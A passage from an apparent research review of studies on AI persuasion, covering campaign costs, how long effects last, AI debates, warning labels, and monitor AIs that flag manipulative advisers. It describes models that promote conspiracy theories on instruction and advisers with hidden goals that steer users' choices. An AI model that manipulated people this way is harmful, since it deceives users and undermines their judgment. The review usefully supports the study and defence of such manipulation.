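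The simplest explanation for the small gains from tailoring is that people mostly respond to the same arguments. Suppose one argument moves half of the population by 9 points and the other half by 7, and a second argument does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves the average by 8 points, while perfect tailoring moves it by 9. An AI that picks the better argument for 70 percent of people moves it by 8.4. That gain of 0.4 points is about as large as the one in the UK study. Tailoring could add much more only if people differed more in what persuades them, or if the AI were much better at picking the right argument for each person.

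This is mildly reassuring about a crowd's ability to correct itself. If one strong argument persuades nearly as well as arguments tailored to each person, opponents can prepare a reply to it. They can't see the private conversations, but they can probably guess what the chatbot is saying, or talk to it themselves.

### Conversation or a single message

Argyle and colleagues' results on conversation also differ from those of the UK study. Nearly 3,700 Americans gave their opinions on immigration or on what schools should teach. Some then read a single AI-written argument against their view, either generic or tailored, while others had a six-turn conversation with a chatbot that debated them or interviewed them about their reasons. All the approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither kind of conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

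Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. If Argyle and colleagues divided their participants evenly across two studies and five groups, each group had about 370 people, so a difference of a point or two would be hard to detect.

The amount of information may explain more. Argyle and colleagues' chatbots made the same core claims in every condition, so a conversation added interaction but little new information. In the UK study, longer conversations also let the models add facts, and the models that made the most claims were usually the most persuasive. The interviewing approach, which relied on questions, was often the least effective in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. Similarly, in the UK study, telling a model to draw out the listener's views before arguing worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

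If this is right, a campaign could get much of a chatbot's benefit by putting the same facts in a leaflet, provided people read it to the end. A chatbot's advantage may be that people will sit through 20 facts in a conversation but give up on a leaflet after three.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what it would cost to persuade voters with a chatbot instead of advertisements. In the first experiment, about 5,200 Americans who had agreed to take a survey talked to a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately,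 and by about 5 points five weeks later. A second experiment, using real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, also found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They placed ads on Meta's social media platforms, with some ads offering $1 for a conversation, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of each contact divided by the share of contacts that change someone's mind. If each conversation costs $3.68 and 5 percent of conversations persuade someone, the cost is about $74 per persuaded voter.

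| Method | Cost of each contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the journal version. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports a policy, which is easier to achieve than changing someone's vote.

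The comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect Chen and colleagues assumed would survive outside the experiment. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive when people saw it as an ordinary YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, but they used the lowest, 1 percent. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. With the median answer, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Even with the 1 percent assumption for the ad, the three chatbot figures would rise to between $96 and $147 if only half of the chatbot's effect survived.

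The chatbot would probably lose some of its effect outside the experiments, which took place on Prolific. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than those from Prolific. But someone who has chosen to type replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot should lose less of its effect than the ad.

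A more persuasive chatbot would also cost less per persuaded voter; doubling the effect of each conversation would halve the cost. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025 and instructed them to listen, build rapport and show compassion, as door-to-door canvassers are trained to do. The UK study suggests that a chatbot that gave many facts would have been more persuasive, and newer models beat expert debaters in 2026.

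### Limited attention

Cheaper AI would hardly change these costs. Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation, while using ordinary Meta ads to find someone to talk to it cost $3.63. If the AI were free, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $73. Replacing the AI with an equally persuasive person who earns $20 an hour and spends nine minutes on each conversation would raise it to about $133. Using AI instead of a person therefore cuts the cost by less than half in this example, because most of the remaining cost is for the ads.

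People's unwillingness to talk to a chatbot also limits how many voters it can reach. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 (fewer than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Recruiting all of Prolific's 110,000 or so active US users would persuade 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000.

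Chen and colleagues conclude that older methods are easier to scale up. Their totals don't show this very clearly, because the ad and the Meta chatbot would persuade almost the same share of the people who saw them, about 1 in 2,000 for the ad and 1 in 2,300 for the chatbot. But the ad's total again assumes that only 1 percent of its effect remains. At 14 percent, the total would be nearly 300,000. The chatbot's total may also be too high, because a university ran the Meta ads, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organizations.

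Campaigns that text voters directly avoid paying for ads, but they still need replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a campaign's AI agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry call such messages a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. One campaign reported a 1.7 percent response rate in 2026, which gives the skeptics some support.

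### If both sides buy the same tools

Both sides can buy the same tools, but their chatbots' effects would cancel out only if the two sides also had similar budgets, similarly persuasive models and similar access to voters. Models may be the easiest of these to match, given how well a small open-source model performed after persuasion training.

Chatbots can have unequal effects even when both sides use the same model. In the US election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 1.5 points toward Trump. If the candidates had equally many supporters and each side's chatbot talked to all of the other side's supporters, the average voter would end up 1.2 points closer to Harris. Some of the gap between the two effects may be chance, and it could easily differ in another election. But there's no general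 reason to expect the same model to argue equally well for any two candidates.

Two campaigns can also cancel out each other's effect on the vote count without correcting what either told people. If each side's chatbot gets a reply from a random 2 percent of voters, only 4 voters in 10,000 will talk to both. The overlap would be larger in practice, because some people enjoy talking about politics and will answer anyone, but most people who talked to one chatbot would still never hear the other's answer to its claims.

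Many contests don't have two well-funded sides. A company that wants a local ballot measure to pass may face only a few volunteers, and the Massachusetts experiment suggests that chatbots are especially persuasive on such measures.

An AI company that favors one side has a further advantage if people already use its chatbot every day. Opponents could build an equally persuasive chatbot, but they would still have to pay to get people to talk to it.

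## How long AI persuasion lasts and what repeated contact adds

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could read its arguments on an issue dozens of times a year. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions a few minutes after a single conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or what another conversation would add. Researchers can study duration by surveying participants again later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable then. When retention falls to zero, people who talked to the chatbot hold the same average opinion as the control group, so attitudes have fully corrected themselves.

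Follow-up surveys don't show why an effect has faded. Some people forget the arguments, and others hear the opposing case from a friend or the news. If a campaign kept people from hearing the opposing case, its effect would fade only through forgetting.

### One month later and ten months later

In the large 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The study's figures imply an immediate effect of about 10 points, so roughly 4 points were left. The effects of Chen and colleagues' tuition chatbot and their video of a teacher both faded about as much in five weeks, which suggests that AI persuasion wears off about as quickly as other kinds.

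*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that a chatbot's effect on political opinions was still statistically significant about 29 days later. Walter had 811 Americans talk to one of two chatbots for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. One argued for keeping aid at its current level, the middle option on a seven-point scale. Walter told the other, used for comparison, to make people more confident in the opinion they already held. The first chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the second did. People who recognize a follow-up survey may repeat their last answer to be consistent, so Walter made the follow-up look unrelated, with a different researcher name, a new layout and extra questions. Seventy percent of the participants took it. Part of the effect may have come from the comparison group becoming more stubborn.

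The longest follow-up comes from a revised version of the study with debaters and canvassers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. About 69 percent of those who had discussed British policy rated their agreement again.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Retention |
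|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was probably real, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, and was 1.5 points larger than the human one. These results don't show that AI persuasion fades more slowly, because the estimates are uncertain enough that both kinds of persuader may have kept the same share of their initial effect. In that case, the AI was ahead later only because it started further ahead.

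Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had some reason to expect it would. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think critically about each claim, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. They also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They did not preregister the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the same statistical models as the original experiments.

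In the revised version, the effect on donations was 21.3 pence for the AI and 6.6 pence for the canvassers. It was no longer detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

One conversation is therefore a weak way to influence an election many months away. If a campaign got 2 percent of voters to talk to its chatbot once, and their views shifted by a lasting 1.9 points, the average across all voters would shift by about 0.04 points.

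### Beliefs about conspiracies

AI conversations have had much longer-lasting effects on belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, while a control group talked to it about something else. In the first of two experiments, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group.

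After two months, the average belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points from its level just after the conversation, with a plausible range of a little over 2 points in either direction. Even if the 14 percent of people who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Those figures predate a correction. In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the study's data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In their description of the corrected data, released that September, Costello and colleagues still report a reduction of about 20 percent that remained two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*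 quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding seems to hold, though the exact retention figure is less certain.

The difference in subject may explain why these effects lasted much longer than those on policy attitudes. Someone who learns that a document cited as evidence for a conspiracy theory is a forgery has a specific reason to stop relying on it, and can remember that reason. An opinion about the pension age depends on how a person weighs several considerations, and the next news story may bring a different consideration to mind. People are also more likely to hear both sides of the pension debate than a new argument for a conspiracy theory they have given up.

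If specific facts make an effect last, specific false claims might too. The evidence published in *Science* covers only debunking, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models told to promote conspiracy theories changed average beliefs about as much as models told to debunk them. Participants who had been misled then had a second AI conversation that corrected the false belief, so the experiment couldn't measure how long that belief would have lasted.

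The evidence is mixed on whether talking people out of one conspiracy theory protects them against the next. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had an AI debunk theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. After a second attempt two months later, participants who had talked to that AI had about half the control group's odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people. The team repeated the experiment after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025. About a month later, participants who had talked to the debunking AI were no less likely than the control group to believe conspiracy theories about a shooting at a Michigan church, though their belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower.

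Warmth toward political opponents seems to fade faster than either kind of belief. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes either to an AI playing a Republican or to one that discussed cats and dogs. Most of the added warmth toward Republicans was gone within a week. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), all but one of the effects of the AI conversations had disappeared by the second survey. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that lasted about two weeks, but its follow-up had only 47 participants, so this result deserves little weight.

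### A campaign that returns every month

When a chatbot can keep repeating its case, its total effect depends heavily on how much of the effect survives between conversations. Suppose it argues for the same policy once a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives until the next conversation. The effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. In general, if each conversation adds *a* points and a share *r* survives, the effect just after a conversation levels off at *a* / (1 − *r*). In this example, that is 16.7 points, which falls to 6.7 just before the next conversation.

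A rival with an equally persuasive chatbot talks to the same people every four months. Only 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, of each conversation's effect lasts until the next one, so the rival's total effect is 10.3 points just after a conversation and about 0.3 points just before the next.

Good timing could still put the rival ahead briefly. If one effect simply subtracts from the other and the rival speaks just before the campaign's next conversation, the rival leads by 3.6 points, which would be enough if people voted that day. The campaign can prevent this by also speaking on the last day, which would leave it 6.4 points ahead.

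The ten-month follow-up doesn't fit the assumption that a constant share of the effect survives each month. If 40 percent survived each month, an initial effect of 12.9 points would shrink to almost nothing after ten months. The measured effect was 1.9 points, and even the bottom of its plausible range was 0.4. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month results come from different studies, with different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

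We also can't safely assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a chatbot that has talked to someone every month for a year. In the last two rows, 1.5 of the first conversation's 10 points never fade, and the other 8.5 shrink to 2.5 within a month, leaving a total of 4 points, as before.

| Assumption | Effect just after the 12th conversation | Effect just before the 13th |
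|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month, and every conversation adds 10 points | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 40% survives, but each conversation adds 20% less than the one before | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Every conversation leaves another lasting 1.5 points | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Only the first conversation leaves a lasting 1.5 points | 13.5 | 5.0 |

The part of the persuasive effect that lasts matters little after one conversation, but if it accumulates over repeated conversations, it could account for most of the effect after a year. This accumulation has a limit because the attitude scale has only 100 points.

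Later conversations may shift opinions less than the first, because AI seems to persuade largely by supplying information. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in its first conversation about the pension age may have used its best ones by the third. But repetition of human-written messages can make opinions firmer, and the same might happen with AI. Studies that follow people after a single conversation can't show which effect is stronger.

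### Experiments with repeated conversations

Few experiments have had the same people talk repeatedly to an AI that argues for one conclusion. Sustained exposure is the least tested case, even though it is the central one for an AI that can keep arguing indefinitely.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to a test of sustained AI persuasion. In spring 2025, Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks, with ten exchanges each time. Each participant kept the same model and topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation). The dataset contains 3,080 conversations with 770 people.

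The study was not designed to measure the influence of a one-sided campaign, since the AI was given no conclusion to promote. The AI was instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep its replies short and never let the participant change the subject. After each session, participants reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion. These reports can show whether people felt less persuaded in the fourth week than in the first, but there was no control group to show how far four conversations moved people compared with none.

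Keeping people in the conversation was also difficult. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions. A campaign's chatbot might lose even more, since voters haven't signed up for a study. An AI's ability to continue indefinitely matters little if people stop replying. The problem is smaller for a chatbot that people already use for other things. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

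People may also become more accepting of an AI as they get used to it. In the month-long study in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' measured agreement with the AI rose from just over 20 percent at the start to 28.5 percent in the fourth week, and they probed its answers less. They didn't become better at spotting misinformation on their own. The AI was helping them recognize false stories, so agreeing with it more often may have been reasonable, but the same habit would be harmful if the AI later misled them.

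Other studies of regular chatbot use have looked at people's relationship with the AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) measured how close people felt to a chatbot after five days of use and how comfortable they would be asking it for personal advice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The paper reports that their preferences for emotional support shifted even when they had not chosen to get it from AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another four-week trial, found that people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused the dependence, or people who were becoming dependent may have used the chatbot more.

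A closer relationship could make a chatbot more persuasive. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people who already trusted generative AI changed their beliefs more than those who didn't. But trust was not randomly assigned, so the difference may come from other traits that make people easier to persuade.

Even the expert study didn't test repetition. Its policy participants had about four conversations each on average, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations with an AI that always argues for the same policy, then measure their opinions several months after the last conversation.

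## Opposing AIs, warnings and monitoring assistants

Most AI persuasion experiments leave the listener alone with the AI. In others, researchers give listeners help, such as an opposing AI, a warning, or a second AI that watches the conversation and advises them. On factual questions, this help counts as correcting people if more of them end up with the right answer. On attitudes and choices, it counts as correcting them to the extent that it removes the persuader's effect. Much of this help comes before or during the conversation, so it prevents errors rather than undoing them, and the crowd has fewer to correct afterward.

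### Two AIs with opposite answers

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge better after reading a debate between two AIs or after questioning a single AI. AI safety researchers have proposed such debates as a way for humans to supervise systems that know more than they do. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair stated, correctly, that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and, falsely, that it had only paid for research into them before giving up.

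Each participant first chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate in which two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy, which defended the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. Participants then chose again. The full study covers 507 human decisions, including some by people who also discussed the debate with others.

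| Procedure | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioning one AI | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote of three debate readers | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of the same three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

More people changed their answers after questioning one AI than after reading a debate, but about half of them switched to the wrong answer. Questioning one AI moved 16 people from the wrong answer to the right one and 18 the other way, while debates moved 19 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. People who questioned one AI also gained more confidence, going from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate readers went from 58 to 68. Someone who checks a doubtful claim by questioning the chatbot that made it may therefore become more certain without being better informed.

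The evidence that debates helped is stronger than the evidence that they helped more than questioning one AI. Debate readers started well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so they had more room to improve. They finished only 9 points above the group that questioned one AI, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few people.

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterward from people who had read the same debate but never met, and calculated how each group would have voted. The groups' accuracy is roughly what Condorcet's reasoning predicts. If three people are each right 60 percent of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. Giving confident people more weight makes some sense, since debate readers who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all debate readers.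 But the weighted vote was right in 47 groups, only two more than the simple majority.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their evidence is weak. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the debate about supersonic flights, for example, people might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Correct answers rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the final score was not significantly better than guessing. The questions before and after the debate also differed, so the second set may have been easier. The final score was close to that of people who answered the debated question, but the true difference could be 13 points or more in either direction.

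### Discussion after a debate

Discussing a debate did not make people more accurate. When small groups chatted online for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, the share of correct answers fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. When individuals discussed a debate with two AIs instead, the share rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges, and the results suggest that discussion can lead judges away from the right answer. They instructed some judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In uniform panels, where every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. Minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong (25.8 versus 17.7 percent in panels of three, and 16.5 versus 8.6 percent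 in panels of seven). Requiring the uniform three-judge panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1 percent of correct minority judges gave way to the majority, compared with 27.8 percent of wrong ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The reversal was less certain in panels of three. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so either the mix of models or the mix of personalities could explain the improvement.

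These results don't show that human minorities behave the same way. The AI judges that were wrong may have held more firmly to the beliefs the researchers gave them. But the results are a reason not to treat several copies of one model as independent opinions. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven did not make them significantly more accurate, as one would expect when the judges share their errors.

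### AI that argues against conspiracy theories

An AI can also correct people's false beliefs. In experiments published in 2024, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why in *Just the Facts*. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured how far belief fell on a 100-point scale.

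| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Instructions tell the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 points |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of September 11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This fits the finding that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. But the shorter replies worked just as well with about a third fewer claims, so a few relevant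 facts may persuade as well as many.

The results are also encouraging for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs openly. Taking away the AI's intention to persuade did not weaken the effect, and the researchers detected no weakening when the AI announced that intention. But they could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so they could easily have missed it if the announcement had weakened the effect by a third.

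Costello and colleagues ran a second experiment with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after a conversation about something unrelated. A single message, written to answer the person's own reasons for believing the theory, had an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect. One message is easier to deliver than a conversation, but someone still has to find out what the person believes and why.

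### The same ability used to mislead

AI can promote conspiracy theories about as well as it can debunk them, according to Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), the revised version of a study mentioned earlier. The 3,996 American participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

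In that experiment, after the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is about the best possible case for correction, because the people behind the deception admitted it and corrected it immediately, two things a real campaign would not do.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments also helped. Its arguments for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11 points. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not try to promote the theory and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it still persuaded some people by choosing true facts that pointed toward a false conclusion.

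Some companies' models resist this kind of misuse better than others. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. People who want to mislead the public can choose a model that complies, so one company's resistant model gives the public little protection.

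The truth did have an advantage in what people said they would share. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. No model that argued for a theory raised the proportion who would post in its favor by more than 9 points. If people behave this way on real sites, they would spread corrections more readily than the falsehoods being corrected.

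### Labels and warnings

Labeling a message as AI-written is the simplest form of help, but it doesn't seem to make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

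*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports the same result for conversations. Its 1,500 UK participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. Participants learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98 percent in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

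A third group saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. The effect fell to 6.3 points. People seem to need to know what an AI is trying to do, but knowing the details may not matter much.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasize one side of an issue before talking to an AI that tried to change their view on housing or another political topic. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 percent. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. This specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points and the general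 one by 3.2, a difference too small to matter. A school or an election authority could therefore warn people without knowing what any particular chatbot is doing.

It is less clear how much warnings harm honest persuasion. They did not significantly reduce trust in AI overall, but the experiments did not test whether people also became less willing to accept an accurate correction. In the UK study, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, even though the instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence. A campaign that openly states its purpose would therefore face disapproval that a secretive rival would avoid.

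An ideal warning would make people reject weak arguments and still accept good ones. *Just the Facts* gives some reason to hope for this, because belief in conspiracy theories still fell by about 9 points among people who knew the AI wanted to change their minds. But comparing that result with those of the political experiments is risky, because the studies used different models and subjects, and no experiment here gave the same warning before both a sound argument and a misleading one.

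Warnings can also fail. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. When an AI shopping assistant tried to sell those books, 61.2 percent did. A warning and clear "Sponsored" labels lowered this only to 55.5 percent. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough to rule out that the warning and labels cut the assistant's effect by close to half.

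One possible reason is that choosing a book is a matter of taste, so a seller's enthusiastic description can still be useful. Most buyers also kept their book when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered $1 in its place. The share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. People may also be more wary of attempts to change their politics than of attempts to sell them a novel.

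### A second AI that watches the conversation

A second AI that reads the conversation might show people which of an AI's replies to distrust, which a general warning can't do. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI adviser: hiring a job candidate, choosing a business strategy, picking an investment and deciding which computer files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. Some participants also had a monitor, a second AI that sent them private notes when it detected manipulation but could not block or change anything the adviser wrote.

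People made the choice that a manipulative adviser pushed 65.4 percent of the time without the monitor and 30.4 percent with it. The monitor helped least in the hiring decision, where the 19-point drop was not statistically significant. No group made the decisions without an adviser, so people might have made some of the remaining bad choices anyway.

The monitor was a weaker model than the adviser it watched. Wachowiak and colleagues explored this further in simulations where an AI also played the user. Manipulation succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a monitor, 13.5 percent with a monitor no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the adviser. Defenders may therefore not need models as capable as the persuader's. But the simulated users followed the monitor's advice more closely than real people did, so the exact figures mean little for human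 users.

Monitors also interfere with honest advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, participants with a monitor made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the monitor sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as pressure. In the investment task, it flagged an honest adviser's repeated support for the best fund as suspicious.

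Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 5 of every 100 conversations are manipulative and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The monitor would prevent about 2 bad decisions and cause about 8. It would do more good than harm only if at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. This calculation probably understates the monitor's value, since some of the refusals it caused were harmless. In the file task, for example, users often offered the honest assistant the particular files it needed instead of a whole folder. A manipulated decision may also be much more harmful than an overcautious one.

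Other monitors have worked in similar experiments. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favoritism toward certain brands. A browser assistant that warned people when it detected such a tactic reduced the share of steered recommendations they followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. Making people write a response to each warning had no clear extra benefit. Briefing them about the tactics beforehand did not significantly help either, which seems to conflict with the political warning experiments. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

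The warnings changed how participants behaved, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative reply. People may be able to resist manipulation without learning to recognize it. If so, they would have little protection once the monitoring assistant was gone.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave users more detail through an interface that named the tactic behind a reply, highlighted the manipulative words and explained what hidden goal they might serve. Among 488 people who asked a manipulative AI for advice, those with the interface moved 78 percent less toward the AI's goal than those without it. They also thought the AI was less reliable and less ethical. Every participant had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment can't show how much the interface would undermine an honest one.

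### Who would get this help

The researchers in all these experiments made sure that people received the help, but the law guarantees very little of it outside a study. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this kind of notice made no difference in the UK experiment. As *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points out, EU law also requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but that rule does not cover chatbots. Even a law requiring chatbots to disclose their purpose would depend on operators telling the truth, and those running the most deceptive campaigns would have the most reason to lie.

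Someone has to provide the opposing AI. A campaign won't include its rival's AI in its own chatbot, and the participants who read both sides of a debate were paid to do so. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots could show both sides of a disputed question by default, but many users want one short answer.

People can install a monitor themselves, but those who need it most may be the least likely to do so. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Such people would also see less reason to have a second AI check the first. Others may worry about privacy, since a monitor has to read the whole conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their monitor on an openly available model partly so that it could eventually run on the user's own device.

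Low uptake would leave most of a campaign's influence in place. If a chatbot moves opinions by 10 points and a warning halves the effect, but only one person in ten sees the warning, the average effect is still 9.5 points.

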